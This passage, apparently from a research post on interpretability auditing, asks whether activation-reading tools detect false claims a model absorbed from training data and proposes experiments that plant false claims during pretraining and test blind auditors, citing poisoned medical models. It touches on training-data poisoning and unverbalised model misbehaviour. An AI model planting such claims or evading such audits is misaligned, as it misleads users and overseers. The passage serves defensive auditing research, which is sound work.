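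A false claim about baking is minor by comparison. The team's stated priorities are catching misbehaviour that models don't put into words, tracing its causes, and doing basic research. They don't include searching for ordinary factual errors. The tools might still find some, as they found the mistranslated training examples, but a developer worried about factual errors would currently do better to spend the money on extracting and checking answers.

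### Would the tools find a claim absorbed from the web?

Success with planted claims probably only partly carries over to claims absorbed from the web. Planted claims are much more concentrated in the training text, and the auditor often has a copy of the model from just before it learned them. The mixing experiments suggest that scattering a claim among other text would remove most of what model diffing detects. Oracles and autoencoders are more likely to work because they don't need an earlier version of the model, but nearly all of their successes also involve recent, narrow training.

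A direct test would plant the claims during pretraining. Researchers could write several hundred false claims on unrelated subjects and scatter them through the training text, varying the number of pages per claim from ten to ten thousand. They would also include pages that contradict some of the claims. They would add an equal number of obscure but true claims to check whether a tool detects falsehood or only unusual subjects. After normal chat training, they would question the model about every claim to see which ones it had absorbed.

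After that, they would give the model to auditors who have no list of the claims and don't know their subjects. One group would get the tools that read activations, and another would spend the same amount of money on extracting and checking answers. The share of absorbed claims that each group found would show which approach works better. Comparing the claims found with the number of pages behind each one would show how often the web has to repeat a falsehood before anyone can detect it by reading activations. They would also need to count false alarms, since an auditor who reports every unusual belief will find the false ones too.

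Parts of this already exist. The clean and poisoned medical models that Alber and colleagues trained would make a good first test, though they are small and had no chat training. Auditors could also compare the poisoned models with the clean one to find out whether model diffing works when false articles make up a thousandth of a percent of the training text rather than half of it.

A second experiment could use errors that nobody planted. Researchers could take an open model with public training data, ask it a very large set of questions, and list the answers that are wrong every time. They would keep the list secret and see how many of these errors other auditors found by reading activations. This would cost less than training a new model, and the errors would be real. But the list would contain only errors that researchers had already found by asking questions, so the experiment could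 show that a tool misses known errors but not how many unknown ones it would find.
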